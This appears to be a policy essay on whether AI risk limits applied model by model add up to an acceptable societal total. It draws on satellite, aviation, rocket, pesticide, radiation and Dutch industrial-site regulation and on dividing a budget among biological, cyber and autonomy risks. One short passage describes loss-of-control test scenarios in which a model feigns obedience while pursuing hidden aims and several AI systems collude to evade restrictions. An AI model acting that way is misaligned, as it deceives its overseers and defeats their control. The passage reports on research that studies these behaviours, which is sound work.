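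The same paper describes a failure of the method behind such estimates. In August 2024, someone found a 2.5 kg piece of aluminium on a farm in Saskatchewan, Canada, and SpaceX engineers traced it to a Starlink satellite. Standard software from NASA and from the European Space Agency had predicted that this part would burn up. Starlink says that no other fragment is known to have survived contrary to the predictions, and that the circumstances were unusual. A rocket fault had left this satellite and others in too low an orbit, and some came down without tumbling, so they broke up later than normal.

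Starlink has since corrected its calculations. It also steers satellites towards the open ocean in case its analysis is wrong, and its figure of 1 in 100 million partly depends on that steering. These are good precautions, but the software error could have affected every satellite assessed with the same tools, and 8,400 small errors in the same direction would add up just as the risks do.

The FAA's estimate and Starlink's imply totals that differ by a factor of more than 6,000. Yet both per-satellite estimates, 6 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million, pass the test. Since the licence doesn't depend on which estimate is right, a rule applied to one satellite at a time gives the regulator no reason to find out.

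A paper by Ewan Wright of the University of British Columbia and colleagues, published in the journal *Space Policy* in February 2026, examined what would happen if a little debris survived from every satellite. The paper covered 11 constellations with 73,369 satellites in total. If the smallest lethal amount of debris from each one reached the ground, there would be a 40% chance of at least one casualty, according to David, in *Satellite megaconstellations continue to grow. Could their debris fall on us?*

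A 40% chance corresponds to about 0.51 expected casualties. If we count one re-entry per satellite, the average risk is about 7 in a million, one fourteenth of the limit. Satellites could therefore each pass by a wide margin and still create a large collective risk. Wright and colleagues recommend that regulators assess the collective risk of whole constellations and require independent checks of any claim that satellites burn up entirely. David notes that they found many existing limits apply per satellite, while those that address collective risk differ greatly from one another.

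### What re-entries have added up to so far

Pardini and Anselmo estimated the casualties to expect each year from satellites, rocket stages and large pieces of debris that fall back to Earth without control. They used the 2,355 such objects that re-entered between 2010 and 2024, so they didn't have to guess which constellations companies will build. For each object, they estimated the area of dangerous debris from its mass and multiplied this by the expected number of casualties per square metre under its orbit. Then they added up the results for each year.

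From 2010 to 2020, the chance of at least one casualty on the ground was about 2% per year or less. By 2024 it had risen to between 5% and 10%, depending on the formula for the debris area. Pardini and Anselmo consider their results accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3.

The increase does not depend on who is right about Starlink. The expected number of casualties still roughly tripled when the analysis excluded every object lighter than 300 kg, including all the first-generation Starlink satellites. Rocket stages were the largest source of risk among the remaining objects. Starlink affects the forecast to 2035 much more than it affects current risk.

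Their figures also show that the total risk can rise while the average object becomes safer. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of uncontrolled re-entries increased sevenfold, while the total probability of a casualty increased three- or fourfold. The average risk per re-entry therefore fell by about half, so a regulator who looked only at individual objects would have seen an improvement.

*Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries* (Byers, Wright and colleagues, 2022) estimated about a 10% chance that rocket stages alone would cause one or more casualties over a decade if practices did not change. The paper argues that the 1 in 10,000 limit does not account for the cumulative effect of more launches. It also found that people in countries near the equator face more of the danger because of the orbits where companies and governments leave their rockets. A rocket stage is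 at least three times as likely to re-enter over the latitudes of Jakarta, Dhaka or Lagos as over those of Washington, Beijing or Moscow.

AI differs from satellites in ways that affect how well this evidence applies. Regulators can count and weigh satellites, and the worst outcome they usually consider is a few casualties or the loss of an airliner. The risk from one falling satellite also depends little on the others, which may not be true of AI models. But the satellite case shows that growth alone can make a sensible limit for one object a poor limit for an industry.

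### A ceiling, not a forecast

An AI company could fairly object that the 40-model example adds up the models' limits, not their actual risks. A limit is the most risk a model may carry, and most models might be far below theirs. In that case, 1.2 in 1,000 is the maximum total, and the true total could be within the tolerance.

This is correct, and nobody should use a sum of limits to estimate danger. If Starlink's figures are right, actual risk can be thousands of times lower than a limit allows.

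However, the aggregate tolerance is also a ceiling. If the rule permits twelve times as much risk as society accepts, safety depends on companies choosing to stay well below their limits. They may have less reason to do so when safeguards are expensive or competitors are catching up.

In the example, the total stays below the tolerance only if the average risk per model in each domain is less than a twelfth of the limit. Ten of the 120 risks would use up the whole tolerance if they were at the limit, even if the other 110 were zero, and those ten could come from four models.

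The satellite estimates vary too widely to give a general rule for how far below their limits satellites will be. The average satellite is at about 60% of its limit in the FAA's projection and about 7% in the scenario from Wright and colleagues, while Starlink's figure is at most 0.01%.

Total risk can exceed even the sum of the limits if regulators let some operators exceed theirs. Byers and colleagues report that the US Air Force waived the re-entry requirements for 37 of the 66 launches conducted for it between 2011 and 2018, because rockets that complied would have cost too much. NASA waived them seven times between 2008 and 2018. One of those launches had an estimated casualty risk of 1 in 600, almost 17 times the limit. Byers and colleagues also cite an estimate that 80% of the rocket stages that re-entered between 2010 and 2020 exceeded the limit.

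Some objects exceed the limit even though no one granted them a waiver. A rocket stage can meet the limit at launch but exceed it when it comes down decades later, because the population below it has grown. An AI model could similarly become more dangerous after its test, for instance if more people gained access to the laboratory equipment needed to act on its advice.

Someone has to add up the risk estimates to find out whether the total is below the ceiling. A list of models that passed is not enough, because it only shows that each one was somewhere below its limit. Pardini and Anselmo could add up the estimates for satellites because public records list what re-entered and another database gives the masses. An AI regulator would need comparable estimates from every developer, including estimates for models that passed easily.

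The historical record provides a rough check on the satellite estimates. According to the Aerospace Corporation analysis, the only person known to have been touched by falling space debris is a woman in Tulsa, Oklahoma. A light fragment brushed her shoulder without injuring her. Pardini and Anselmo calculate that if the true risk were three times their estimate, the chance of no casualties in the whole space age would be less than 1%, so they probably haven't underestimated the risk by much.

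When catastrophes are rare, a regulator can learn much less from a record without any. The society in the 40-model example is running twelve times the risk it agreed to, but it still has a 98.8% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe. If it had kept to its tolerance, the chance would have been 99.9%. These chances are so close that ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help the society tell whether it had exceeded its tolerance.

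## How have other industries divided a limit among hazards and operators?

If a society cannot tell from its accident record whether it is within its tolerance, it has to set the right limits beforehand. One way is to divide the total tolerance until each part is small enough for an engineer or inspector to check. Regulators of aircraft, rockets, pesticides, radiation and chemical plants have used some version of this method. Most divide a limit among the hazards of one machine or product. Far fewer divide it among machines that belong to different companies, as AI would require.

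### Aircraft: one in a billion flight hours

Under American and European guidance, a system failure that would probably destroy an airliner should have an average probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), written for aircraft manufacturers, traces this figure to the certification of Concorde. British regulators reached it in four steps:

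1. Severe accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours.
2. About 10% of them resulted from hazards in the aircraft's systems. A new design should therefore have less than one such accident per 10 million flight hours.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures can put the aircraft in, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud.
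4. Dividing 1 in 10 million equally among 100 conditions gives 1 in a billion for each.

The European regulator, EASA, follows the same steps in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which says the figure of 100 was "assumed, arbitrarily". Regulators needed some number because a manufacturer cannot tell whether an aircraft meets the overall target until it has analysed all the systems together. With a fixed share, brake engineers can check their work without waiting for the autopilot engineers.

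The drawback is that the rule no longer necessarily keeps the total within the target, because it limits the probability of each failure condition but not the number of conditions. An aircraft with 300 failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the target accident rate.

Accounts of the first step differ. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, and regulators set the target at one per 10 million because they wanted new aircraft to be safer. In EASA's account, regulators only wanted new aircraft to be no worse. Both accounts lead to 1 in a billion, but they differ on how much risk to accept. Both also depend on an accident record, which AI does not have.

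The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. The probability limit is only one reason for that record. Another rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however improbable. A manufacturer also can't rely on a calculated probability of 1 in a billion if experience shows that the failure does happen.

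Many of the calculations assume that two systems fail independently, so engineers following the guidance look for reasons the systems might fail together. They check whether equipment installed side by side could be damaged together, whether an outside event such as a bird strike or burst tyre could disable several systems, and whether the systems share a design or maintenance error.

Engineers divide the 1 in a billion limit further, because several combinations of faults can produce the same failure condition. In a hypothetical FAA example, seven combinations have a total probability of about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour. That is within the limit, but the design still does not comply, because one combination includes a hidden fault with a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present and the rules allow only 1 in 1,000. This rule is meant to limit how many aircraft fly one failure away from a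 crash.

The FAA exempts emergency lighting and certain other evacuation equipment from its probability limits because nobody can work out the probability of every situation in which passengers might have to evacuate. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A society could treat AI risks that it cannot estimate in the same way, although it could not then claim that its total limit covered them.

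Aviation shows how to divide a limit among hazards, but not among companies. Every new design has the same permitted accident rate per flight hour, so Boeing does not have to accept a lower rate because Airbus also builds aircraft.

### Rockets: one limit for three hazards

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, and it limits the expected number of public casualties from each launch. It used to set a separate limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards: falling debris, toxic releases, and blast waves strong enough to injure people far from an explosion.

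When each hazard has its own limit, a launch can fail even though it is safer than one that passes. Suppose one launch has a risk of 28 in a million from each of three hazards, or 84 in a million altogether, and passes. Another has a risk of 45 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other two hazards, or 55 in a million altogether. It fails because its debris risk exceeds the limit, even though its total risk to the public is lower.

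In 2013, SpaceX could not meet the FAA's limit on the risk from blast waves for a launch. The FAA's *Waiver to Space Exploration Technologies Corporation of Acceptable Risk Limit for Launch* (2013) lifted that limit but capped the launch's collective risk at 0.0001 expected casualties.

FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) made this the general rule, setting a single limit of 100 in a million (1 in 10,000) for the sum of the three hazards. The US Air Force and NASA had adopted the same figure in 2010. The Air Force had by then conducted more than 5,000 launches under the limit of 30 in a million, and it concluded that a limit of 100 in a million for the sum would not harm public safety.

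The launch record is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Even if all 5,000 launches had carried the full 30 in a million from each hazard, the expected total would have been only 0.45 casualties, with a 64% chance of none. A clean record is therefore little help in distinguishing a limit of 90 in a million from one of 100, or even one twice as high.

The permitted total rose further because the FAA rounds the estimated risk to one significant digit. If a launch's expected casualties are estimated at 149 in a million, the figure rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and the launch passes. That estimate is almost two thirds higher than the total of 90 in a million that the old limits allowed. The FAA expected the change to save industry and government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million, because launches between 90 and 149 in a million would no longer need waivers.

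ACTA, a company that analyses launch risks, objected that the difference between 100 and 149 in a million was "real and significant". The FAA replied that the estimates were too uncertain for a second digit to be meaningful. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, yet estimates of its chance of failing on its next mission ranged from less than 2% to more than 4%, depending on which valid method was used. The uncertainty is greater for a new rocket. After two successful flights, the standard method gives a 28% chance of failure, and there is about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice that.

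Uncertainty doesn't justify rounding in the operator's favour, though the FAA is right that nobody can measure these risks precisely. ACTA suggested a limit of 9 in 100,000, which with rounding would have allowed up to 95 in a million and kept the total close to what was intended. The FAA rejected this limit because it implied too much precision.

The FAA declined when Blue Origin, another rocket company, asked for a limit ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000. Blue Origin noted that government launch sites had already waived their limits up to that level for some non-commercial re-entries. The FAA answered that too few missions with a risk above 1 in 10,000 had flown without casualties to justify the change, and that a normal limit should be stricter than what a regulator might accept in unusual circumstances.

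### What counts as one mission

The 2016 rule also separated the limits for launch and re-entry, which have each been 1 in 10,000 for orbital missions since then. In 2010, when SpaceX wanted to bring its Dragon capsule back from orbit, the two phases shared a limit of 30 in a million. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Mission Risk Restriction for Reentry and a Reentry Vehicle* (2010) concerned that limit. The FAA reasoned that launch and re-entry are separate events, and that under a shared limit the re-entry calculation would depend on how likely the launch was to fail.

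Suborbital flights, which go up and come down without entering orbit, still had a single limit for the whole trip. XCOR, which was developing suborbital vehicles, had argued for this, saying that nothing that happens between launch and re-entry could stop the vehicle from coming down.

SpaceX's Starship did not fit either category. On its test flights from Texas, the spacecraft almost reached orbit and then fell into the Indian Ocean. The FAA treated these flights as suborbital, so a single limit of 1 in 10,000 covered the whole mission. SpaceX asked for a separate limit for each phase of the flight, and the FAA agreed on 31 July 2024. The waiver, published in the Federal Register (2024), limited each phase to 1 in 10,000 and the whole mission to 2 in 10,000, which doubled the total allowed for the same rocket and route.

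There was a good argument for the waiver, because the old rule gave a larger allowance to a more dangerous flight. If SpaceX had sent Starship into orbit, it would have had two limits without needing a waiver. But a Starship that broke down in orbit could come down almost anywhere, and the FAA estimated that such a random re-entry would carry 40 to 50 times the risk that the limit allows. On the near-orbital path, debris from a failure would almost certainly fall in the ocean.

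Neither of the two limits for an orbital mission covers a random re-entry, in which a spacecraft fails in orbit and falls back by itself. ACTA pointed out this gap in 2014 in comments on the FAA's draft of the new rule, and the FAA agreed in the final rule that it existed. The FAA cannot count this risk because the law allows it to license only deliberate re-entries. A regulator that divides a total among phases or categories has to check that every risk belongs to one of them.

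All these limits apply per mission, so the total permitted risk grows with the number of launches, as it does with falling satellites.

### Pesticides: the risk cup

American pesticide law comes closer to a true total, because it adds up exposures from products that different companies sell and different farmers use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets "tolerances", which are legal limits on the residue of a pesticide in each food. Before 1996, it assessed exposure from each source separately. The Food Quality Protection Act of that year changed the test. A tolerance now counts as safe only if there is a reasonable certainty of no harm from aggregate exposure to the pesticide (EPA, 2026). That includes residues in food and drinking water and exposure from use in homes and on lawns, but not exposure at work.

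EPA's *Agency Actions under the Requirements of the Food Quality Protection Act* (1997) uses a "risk cup" to explain how the agency would apply the test. A full cup is the pesticide's reference dose, the amount a person could take in every day for 70 years without a significant risk of long-term harm other than cancer. EPA planned a similar calculation for cancer. Each use of the pesticide adds exposure to the cup. When the total reaches 100% of the reference dose, EPA cannot approve any new use until the risk comes down.

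EPA had little data on exposure from water, homes and lawns, so it generally set aside between 5% and 20% of the cup for them. This reserve covers sources that the agency knows about but can't yet measure, and EPA can replace the default with an estimate once a company supplies data.

In a hypothetical pesticide's cup, EPA sets aside 15%, and residues on apples, wheat and grapes take up 40%, 25% and 15%, so the cup is 95% full. The manufacturer also wants to sell the pesticide for potatoes, which would add 8% and bring the total to 103%. It could measure the residues on apples and perhaps show that they take up only 30%. It could also make room by telling apple growers to spray less. If it does neither, EPA has to refuse the new use.

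EPA's default assumptions are deliberately cautious, which gives companies a reason to collect better data. A company that can prove its product is safer than EPA assumes can gain room under the limit. A per-model rule for AI gives a company no comparable incentive once its model has passed, because a lower risk estimate does not entitle the company to anything more.

The law also covers chemicals that act alike. If two pesticides harm the body by the same mechanism, a person who eats a little of each may be in as much danger as someone who eats more of one, so EPA considers their cumulative effects when it sets tolerances. In 1997 it had no settled method for this, so it assumed that pesticides with similar structures and toxic effects might share a mechanism, and it made any approvals temporary or conditional. It later completed cumulative assessments for five groups, according to EPA's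 *Assessing Pesticide Cumulative Risk*.

EPA adds the risks of different pesticides together only where it has a scientific reason to think the exposures combine, so there is no single limit for all pesticides. A chemical that damages nerves and one that damages the liver, for example, would have separate limits, even though the same person may eat both.

### When the cup is full

The insecticide chlorpyrifos shows how hard it can be to bring total exposure from many uses back within a limit. In April 2021, a federal appeals court ordered EPA to issue a final rule on chlorpyrifos tolerances by 20 August. EPA could not conclude that aggregate exposure from the existing uses was safe, so its *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocations* (2021) revoked every tolerance.

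Another appeals court disagreed with this remedy. It said EPA should also have considered modifying the tolerances, since the agency had identified 11 crop uses as candidates in 2020. The tolerances took effect again, and EPA told growers they could again use the insecticide on all the crops they covered, subject to the product labels and any state restrictions. In December 2024, EPA (2024) proposed to revoke all the tolerances except those for the 11 crops.

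The law gives EPA a way to determine when the total is too high, but not which use should end. The cup might have room for apples or wheat, but not both. EPA avoided that choice by revoking everything, and the court sent the matter back for it to consider one. An AI regulator that found the total risk too high would face the same problem with models already on the market, and their developers would have as much reason to go to court as the growers did.

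### Radiation: a limit per person and a constraint per source

Radiation protection uses two kinds of limit at once, both recommended by an expert body, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). One of them, the dose limit, caps the radiation that one person may receive in normal situations from all sources within a class of exposure. Nearly all countries have written the ICRP's dose limits into law. A nurse's exposure at work and her exposure as a neighbour of a nuclear plant belong to different classes, so she has a separate limit for each.

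The dose constraint is lower and applies to the dose a person receives from one source. The operator of a nuclear plant can calculate the dose its plant gives to people nearby, but it may not know what they receive from other sources, such as a local hospital or factory. A constraint gives each operator a limit it can meet without knowing about the others.

The usual radiation dose limit for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year. Suppose a regulator sets a constraint of 0.3 millisieverts a year for each site. Someone who lives near three sites that each reach the constraint receives 0.9 millisieverts, which is within the limit. If a fourth such site opens nearby, the dose rises to 1.2, even though every operator has complied. To prevent this, the regulator has to lower the constraint or refuse the fourth site.

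ICRP itself justifies the constraint on grounds of fairness. In *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), it asks operators to optimise protection, which means keeping doses, and the number of people exposed, as low as they reasonably can. But optimisation can treat some people unfairly. A plant might be able to afford either a filter that slightly reduces the dose to 100,000 people in a city or a wall that greatly reduces the dose to three families beside the fence, but not both. If the filter prevents more exposure in total, an operator who compares only the totals would choose it and leave the families with a high dose.

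The constraint rules out such a plan if the families' dose would exceed it. ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection* quotes the ICRP as saying that restrictions on the dose from a particular source are needed to avoid "severely inequitable outcomes". The dose limit served this purpose until 1990, when the ICRP redefined it as the boundary above which a risk is unacceptable. The ICRP then needed something stricter to protect people below that boundary.

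Regulators can't keep track of every very small radiation source, such as each smoke detector. An ICRP consultation draft proposed 0.01 millisieverts as the lowest value for any constraint. One person would have to receive that dose from a hundred sources to reach the full dose limit. An AI budget might similarly leave out small models, as long as somebody occasionally checked how many there were.

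Constraints don't strictly divide the dose limit among sources, since the constraints for all the sources in a country add up to far more than the limit. This does little harm because hardly anyone lives near more than a few sources. AI catastrophes would not be local in this way. A pandemic that started with one company's model could reach people everywhere, so everyone is exposed to risk from every developer. Limits on AI developers would therefore have to add up to no more than the total tolerance for AI risk.

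### Industrial sites: from a national limit to a single plant

Dutch engineers worked out how to derive the criterion line for one chemical plant from a limit for the whole country. A textbook chapter, *Flood risk evaluation*, credits the approach to a 1985 report from TAW, the Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, and to a 1995 paper by Vrijling and colleagues. The approach assumes a line with a slope of −2, so the permitted frequency of an accident with N or more deaths is C/N². The constant C sets the height of the line and has to be derived from the national limit.

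The national criterion limits two quantities together: the average number of deaths per year from an activity, E, and the standard deviation of that number, σ, which measures how much it varies from year to year. An activity that usually kills nobody but occasionally kills thousands has a low average and a high standard deviation. The criterion is

E + k × σ ≤ 100 × β

Here k represents how much society dislikes large accidents, and engineers usually set it at 3. The 100 is a scaling factor for the Netherlands. The policy factor β is higher for risks that people choose and lower for risks that others impose on them.

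The derivation starts with one plant that has one possible accident. If the accident has a small probability p per year and would kill N people, the variance of yearly deaths (the standard deviation squared) is about p × N². A plant exactly on the line has p = C/N², so its variance is C regardless of how many people the accident would kill.

If there are n such plants and their accidents are independent, their variances add up to n × C. The standard deviation for the country is the square root of that, √(n × C). For rare, large accidents the average E is small by comparison, so the engineers leave it out. The criterion becomes k × √(n × C) ≤ 100 × β, which gives

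C = [100 × β / (k × √n)]²

With k = 3, β = 0.03 and 1,000 plants, C is 0.001. This matches the Dutch limit for hazardous sites, which permits accidents with ten or more deaths once in 100,000 years. The omitted term is small. If each of the 1,000 plants had accidents that killed ten people at that rate, the average would be 0.1 deaths per year, compared with 3 for the remaining term.

C is proportional to 1/n, so the limit for each plant becomes stricter as the number of plants rises. The table keeps k and β the same and changes only the number of plants.

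| Plants in the country | C | Accidents with 100 or more deaths, each plant per year | All plants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The last column stays the same, as a total should. The formula also gives a reason for a slope of −2. If a country wants to limit the standard deviation of its yearly deaths, each plant on a line with that slope uses the same amount of the limit, whatever the size of its worst accident. But someone still has to make the value judgement that the standard deviation is the right thing to limit.

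In practice, the Dutch government first developed the line for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all major hazardous sites, rather than deriving it from the formula. The formula reproduces the line if β is 0.03, but β is a policy choice, and other values would have given other lines. The line also stayed fixed for each site, so doubling the number of sites would have doubled the permitted national risk. The formula would instead have halved the permitted frequency at every site.

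The formula holds only if accidents are independent, which is reasonable to assume for filling stations in different towns but not for floods, because one storm can break several dikes. In estimates for the Netherlands, simultaneous flooding of several areas had a significant effect on the national risk. If all n sites always failed together, their standard deviations would add up instead of their variances. C would then have to fall with the square of n instead of with n, so 1,000 sites would each need a limit 1,000 times stricter than the formula gives.

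To draw an F-N curve, flood engineers also have to estimate how many people each flood would kill. *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment* (Jonkman, 2007), a doctoral thesis that Vrijling supervised, is devoted to that problem.

### What the working cases had

Regulators who have made a divided limit work had a countable set of risk sources, a common unit for adding the risks, a body responsible for the total, and the power to refuse anything that would have exceeded the limit.

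| Case | What shares the limit | Unit | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Failure conditions in one design | Probability per flight hour | The certifying authority |
| Rockets | Hazards of one launch or re-entry | Expected casualties | The FAA, which can also grant waivers |
| Pesticides | Uses of one pesticide, or of several that act alike | Fraction of a safe daily dose | EPA, subject to the courts |
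| Radiation | Sources that reach one person | Radiation dose | National regulators |
| Dutch formula | All similar plants in the country | Variation in yearly deaths | Authorities that license sites |

A common unit was easiest to find where a physical measure already existed. A millisievert of radiation from a hospital does the same kind of harm as one from a power plant, so adding them needs no political decision. The FAA could combine the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast waves because it counted casualties from all three, though its estimates for a single rocket could still differ by a factor of two.

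The sources of risk were hard to count. Aviation regulators assumed a number and never made the rule depend on the actual one. EPA has the best count because nobody may legally sell a pesticide for a new use without its approval. The Dutch formula requires the number of plants, but the government did not include that number when it set its line.

A regulator's power to refuse mattered most when the limit became inconvenient. The FAA turned down Blue Origin's request for a tenfold increase, but it doubled the total allowed for Starship after NASA wrote that the test flights were essential to its Moon programme. EPA could stop new uses of a pesticide much more easily than it could withdraw old ones. For AI, this suggests that a regulator should set the total before companies use it up.

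None of these regulators had to decide how much risk one company deserves compared with another. Each aircraft design, rocket launch or Dutch plant gets the same limit as others of its kind, regardless of the owner's size. Pesticide uses that EPA has already approved keep their share of the total allowed exposure, and new uses get what is left.

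## Can biological, cyber and autonomy risks share one budget?

A pandemic, a failed power grid and an AI system that escapes human control have no obvious common unit, unlike doses of radiation. AI developers' frameworks mostly judge these risks separately and do not add them up. Ziosi and colleagues found that criteria for accepting the total risk are often absent or left implicit. Nobody has settled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable, however safe it is in other respects.

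### Ways of combining risks

Existing schemes for assessing AI systems mostly combine risk scores by taking the highest, the average or the sum. A weighted sum can also give more weight to hazards that matter more where the system will operate. More elaborate methods model how the risks affect one another. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether any of these methods work for frontier AI.

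The method used to combine domain scores can reverse a decision about which model is safer. Suppose assessors score two models from 0 to 10 in each domain. Model A scores 9 for biological misuse and 1 each for cyber and autonomy, while model B scores 5 in all three. Model A looks safer if the scores are averaged (3.7 against 5), but model B looks safer if only the highest score counts (5 against 9).

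Averaging lets two small risks hide a large one. Adding a harmless category also improves the result. For example, a fourth domain in which model A scored 0 would lower its average to 2.75 without making anybody safer. Taking the highest score avoids both problems and makes one unacceptable risk enough to reject a model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in its assessment tool, which reports the highest risk level found. But the highest score does not reflect how risks add up, so model B would get the same result if two of its three risks disappeared.

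A shared budget limits total risk, so the biological, cyber and autonomy risks have to be added together. Scores can't be used for this, because a score of 6 does not necessarily mean twice the danger of a score of 3. Each risk has to be expressed as a probability or an amount of harm, in a unit that all three domains share.

### How far each domain has been quantified

Cyber risk has the most data, because criminals attack computer systems every day and most of the harm is financial. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates an expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does.

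The team estimated these quantities for attackers without AI and again for attackers with it. AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models. The exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates are also based on AI as of October 2025, when the best AI model they considered solved 55% of the Cybench tasks. By July 2026 the figure was about 93%.

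All nine models include only monetary losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on critical infrastructure can kill people, but they leave out deaths for simplicity. This omission is a serious gap for a budget meant to limit catastrophes.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated that open public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber damage. Their inputs were largely their own judgments. About 73% of the added damage would come from phishing, email fraud and common malware, and almost none of those crimes is a catastrophe by itself.

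Biological attacks are extremely rare but potentially very lethal. Anterola and colleagues break an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. They do not estimate an expected number of deaths. Sophisticated attempts are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero, and nobody has observed a complete attack of this kind, so the death toll is hypothetical and there is no data to check an estimate against.

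*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* instead surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity on the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) worked through a case in which AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

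Autonomy risk has no precedent. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses simulations in contained environments because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control. Its scenarios include a model that gives obedient answers while pursuing hidden aims, and several AI systems that work together to get around restrictions. Tests like these may show which models are more prone to such behaviour, but they do not give a regulator the expected number of catastrophes per century.

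Anterola and colleagues had the same problem with automated AI research, in which AI systems work on improving AI. This research could make control harder to keep, but they consider it infeasible to model the harm from something that has never happened. Their proposed threshold for it is based on the speed of AI progress rather than an estimate of harm.

The harm from autonomy risks may also be irreversible. After a disastrous cyberattack, a society could repair the damage and tighten its limits, but it might be unable to do either after losing control of a powerful AI system.

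### Dollars, deaths or catastrophes

Campos and colleagues suggest setting limits in economic damage for cyber risk and in casualties for biological risk. Adding the two requires a dollar value for each death. Righetti equates the 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about an outbreak that causes 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. That is $10 million per death, the same rate as in xAI's cut-off for misuse.

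At such a price, the two domains look similar, with cyber misuse at $67.9 billion a year and biological misuse at $100 billion. But most of the cyber figure comes from a steady stream of thefts, while the biological figure comes from an epidemic that kills over a million people about once in 120 years. If a budget capped expected dollar losses, email fraud could use up much of it. Companies could then get back under the cap by preventing fraud, without reducing the risk of an epidemic.

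A society can put risks from different domains in one budget by defining a catastrophe for each domain and adding up the yearly probabilities. Autonomy risk can be included too, because Campos and colleagues allow a developer to describe a harmful scenario in words and set a numerical limit on its probability.

This doesn't remove the value judgment, because the definitions now determine how harms in one domain are weighed against harms in another. Suppose officials lower the threshold for a cyber catastrophe from $100 billion in damage to $1 billion. Many more events would count, and the cyber share of the budget might run out even though no model had become more dangerous.

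### Four rules for dividing the total

Suppose a society counts catastrophes this way and tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of one per year. It could use any of several rules to divide that total among the three domains.

Under an equal-shares rule, each domain gets a third of the budget. Officials can apply this rule without knowing anything about severity or cost, so it is a natural starting point when they know little. But the result depends on how they draw up the list of domains. Splitting cyber misuse into two domains would raise its combined share from a third of the budget to half.

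Weighting shares by severity gives worse catastrophes a smaller permitted probability, so that each domain contributes the same expected harm. If society judges a biological catastrophe to be twice as bad as a cyber catastrophe, and loss of control four times as bad as a cyber catastrophe, then cyber misuse gets 57.1% of the total permitted probability, biological misuse 28.6% and autonomy risk 14.3%.

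The rule gives the most protection against the worst failures, but it is very sensitive to extreme cases. Suppose cyber and biological catastrophes would each kill a million people and loss of control would kill all 8 billion, which is 8,000 times as many. The limit for autonomy risk would then be about 1 in 160 million per year, stricter than the 1 in 100 million that Stuart Russell asked companies to prove. No current method could show that a model meets such a limit, so in practice the rule would ban any model that posed a credible risk of loss of control.

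**One option is to set a separate ceiling for each domain and allow no trading between them.** Each ceiling can have its own unit, so nobody has to put a monetary value on a death or compare a pandemic with a blackout. A model that exceeds one ceiling fails, however low its other risks are. This option would also change companies' current practice the least.

If the ceilings for biological, cyber and autonomy risks are in different units, nobody can add them up to check whether they fit within society's tolerance. A common unit solves that problem, but as long as the ceilings stay separate, a model can fail by exceeding one of them even though its total risk is lower than that of a model that passes. The FAA merged its limits for three launch hazards for this reason.

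**Least total cost.** Society chooses the shares that make meeting the total as cheap as possible. Economists would usually start with this method, because any other division costs more for the same total probability of catastrophe. It is difficult to apply because somebody has to know what it costs to reduce each risk.

### Deriving the cheapest division

The cheapest division of a total risk budget is the one where the marginal cost, the cost of removing one more unit of risk, is equal in every domain. If the marginal cost is $3 million for cyber risk and $1 million for biological risk, society could let cyber risk rise by a unit, saving $3 million, and spend $1 million to lower biological risk by a unit. Total risk would stay the same, with $2 million left over. Such savings remain possible until the marginal costs are equal.

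To turn this into shares, let r₀ be a domain's annual risk before any safeguards and r the risk that remains. A simple formula for the cost of getting from one to the other is

cost = a × ln(r₀/r)

Each halving of the risk then costs the same amount, and a is larger for a domain where risk is harder to reduce. The marginal cost is a/r. Setting it equal to the same number, λ, in every domain gives r = a/λ. The remaining risks have to add up to the total tolerance, T, so λ is the sum of all the a's divided by T. Therefore

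r = T × a / (sum of all a's)

Each domain's share is proportional to its a. The starting risk r₀ drops out, as long as every domain starts above its share.

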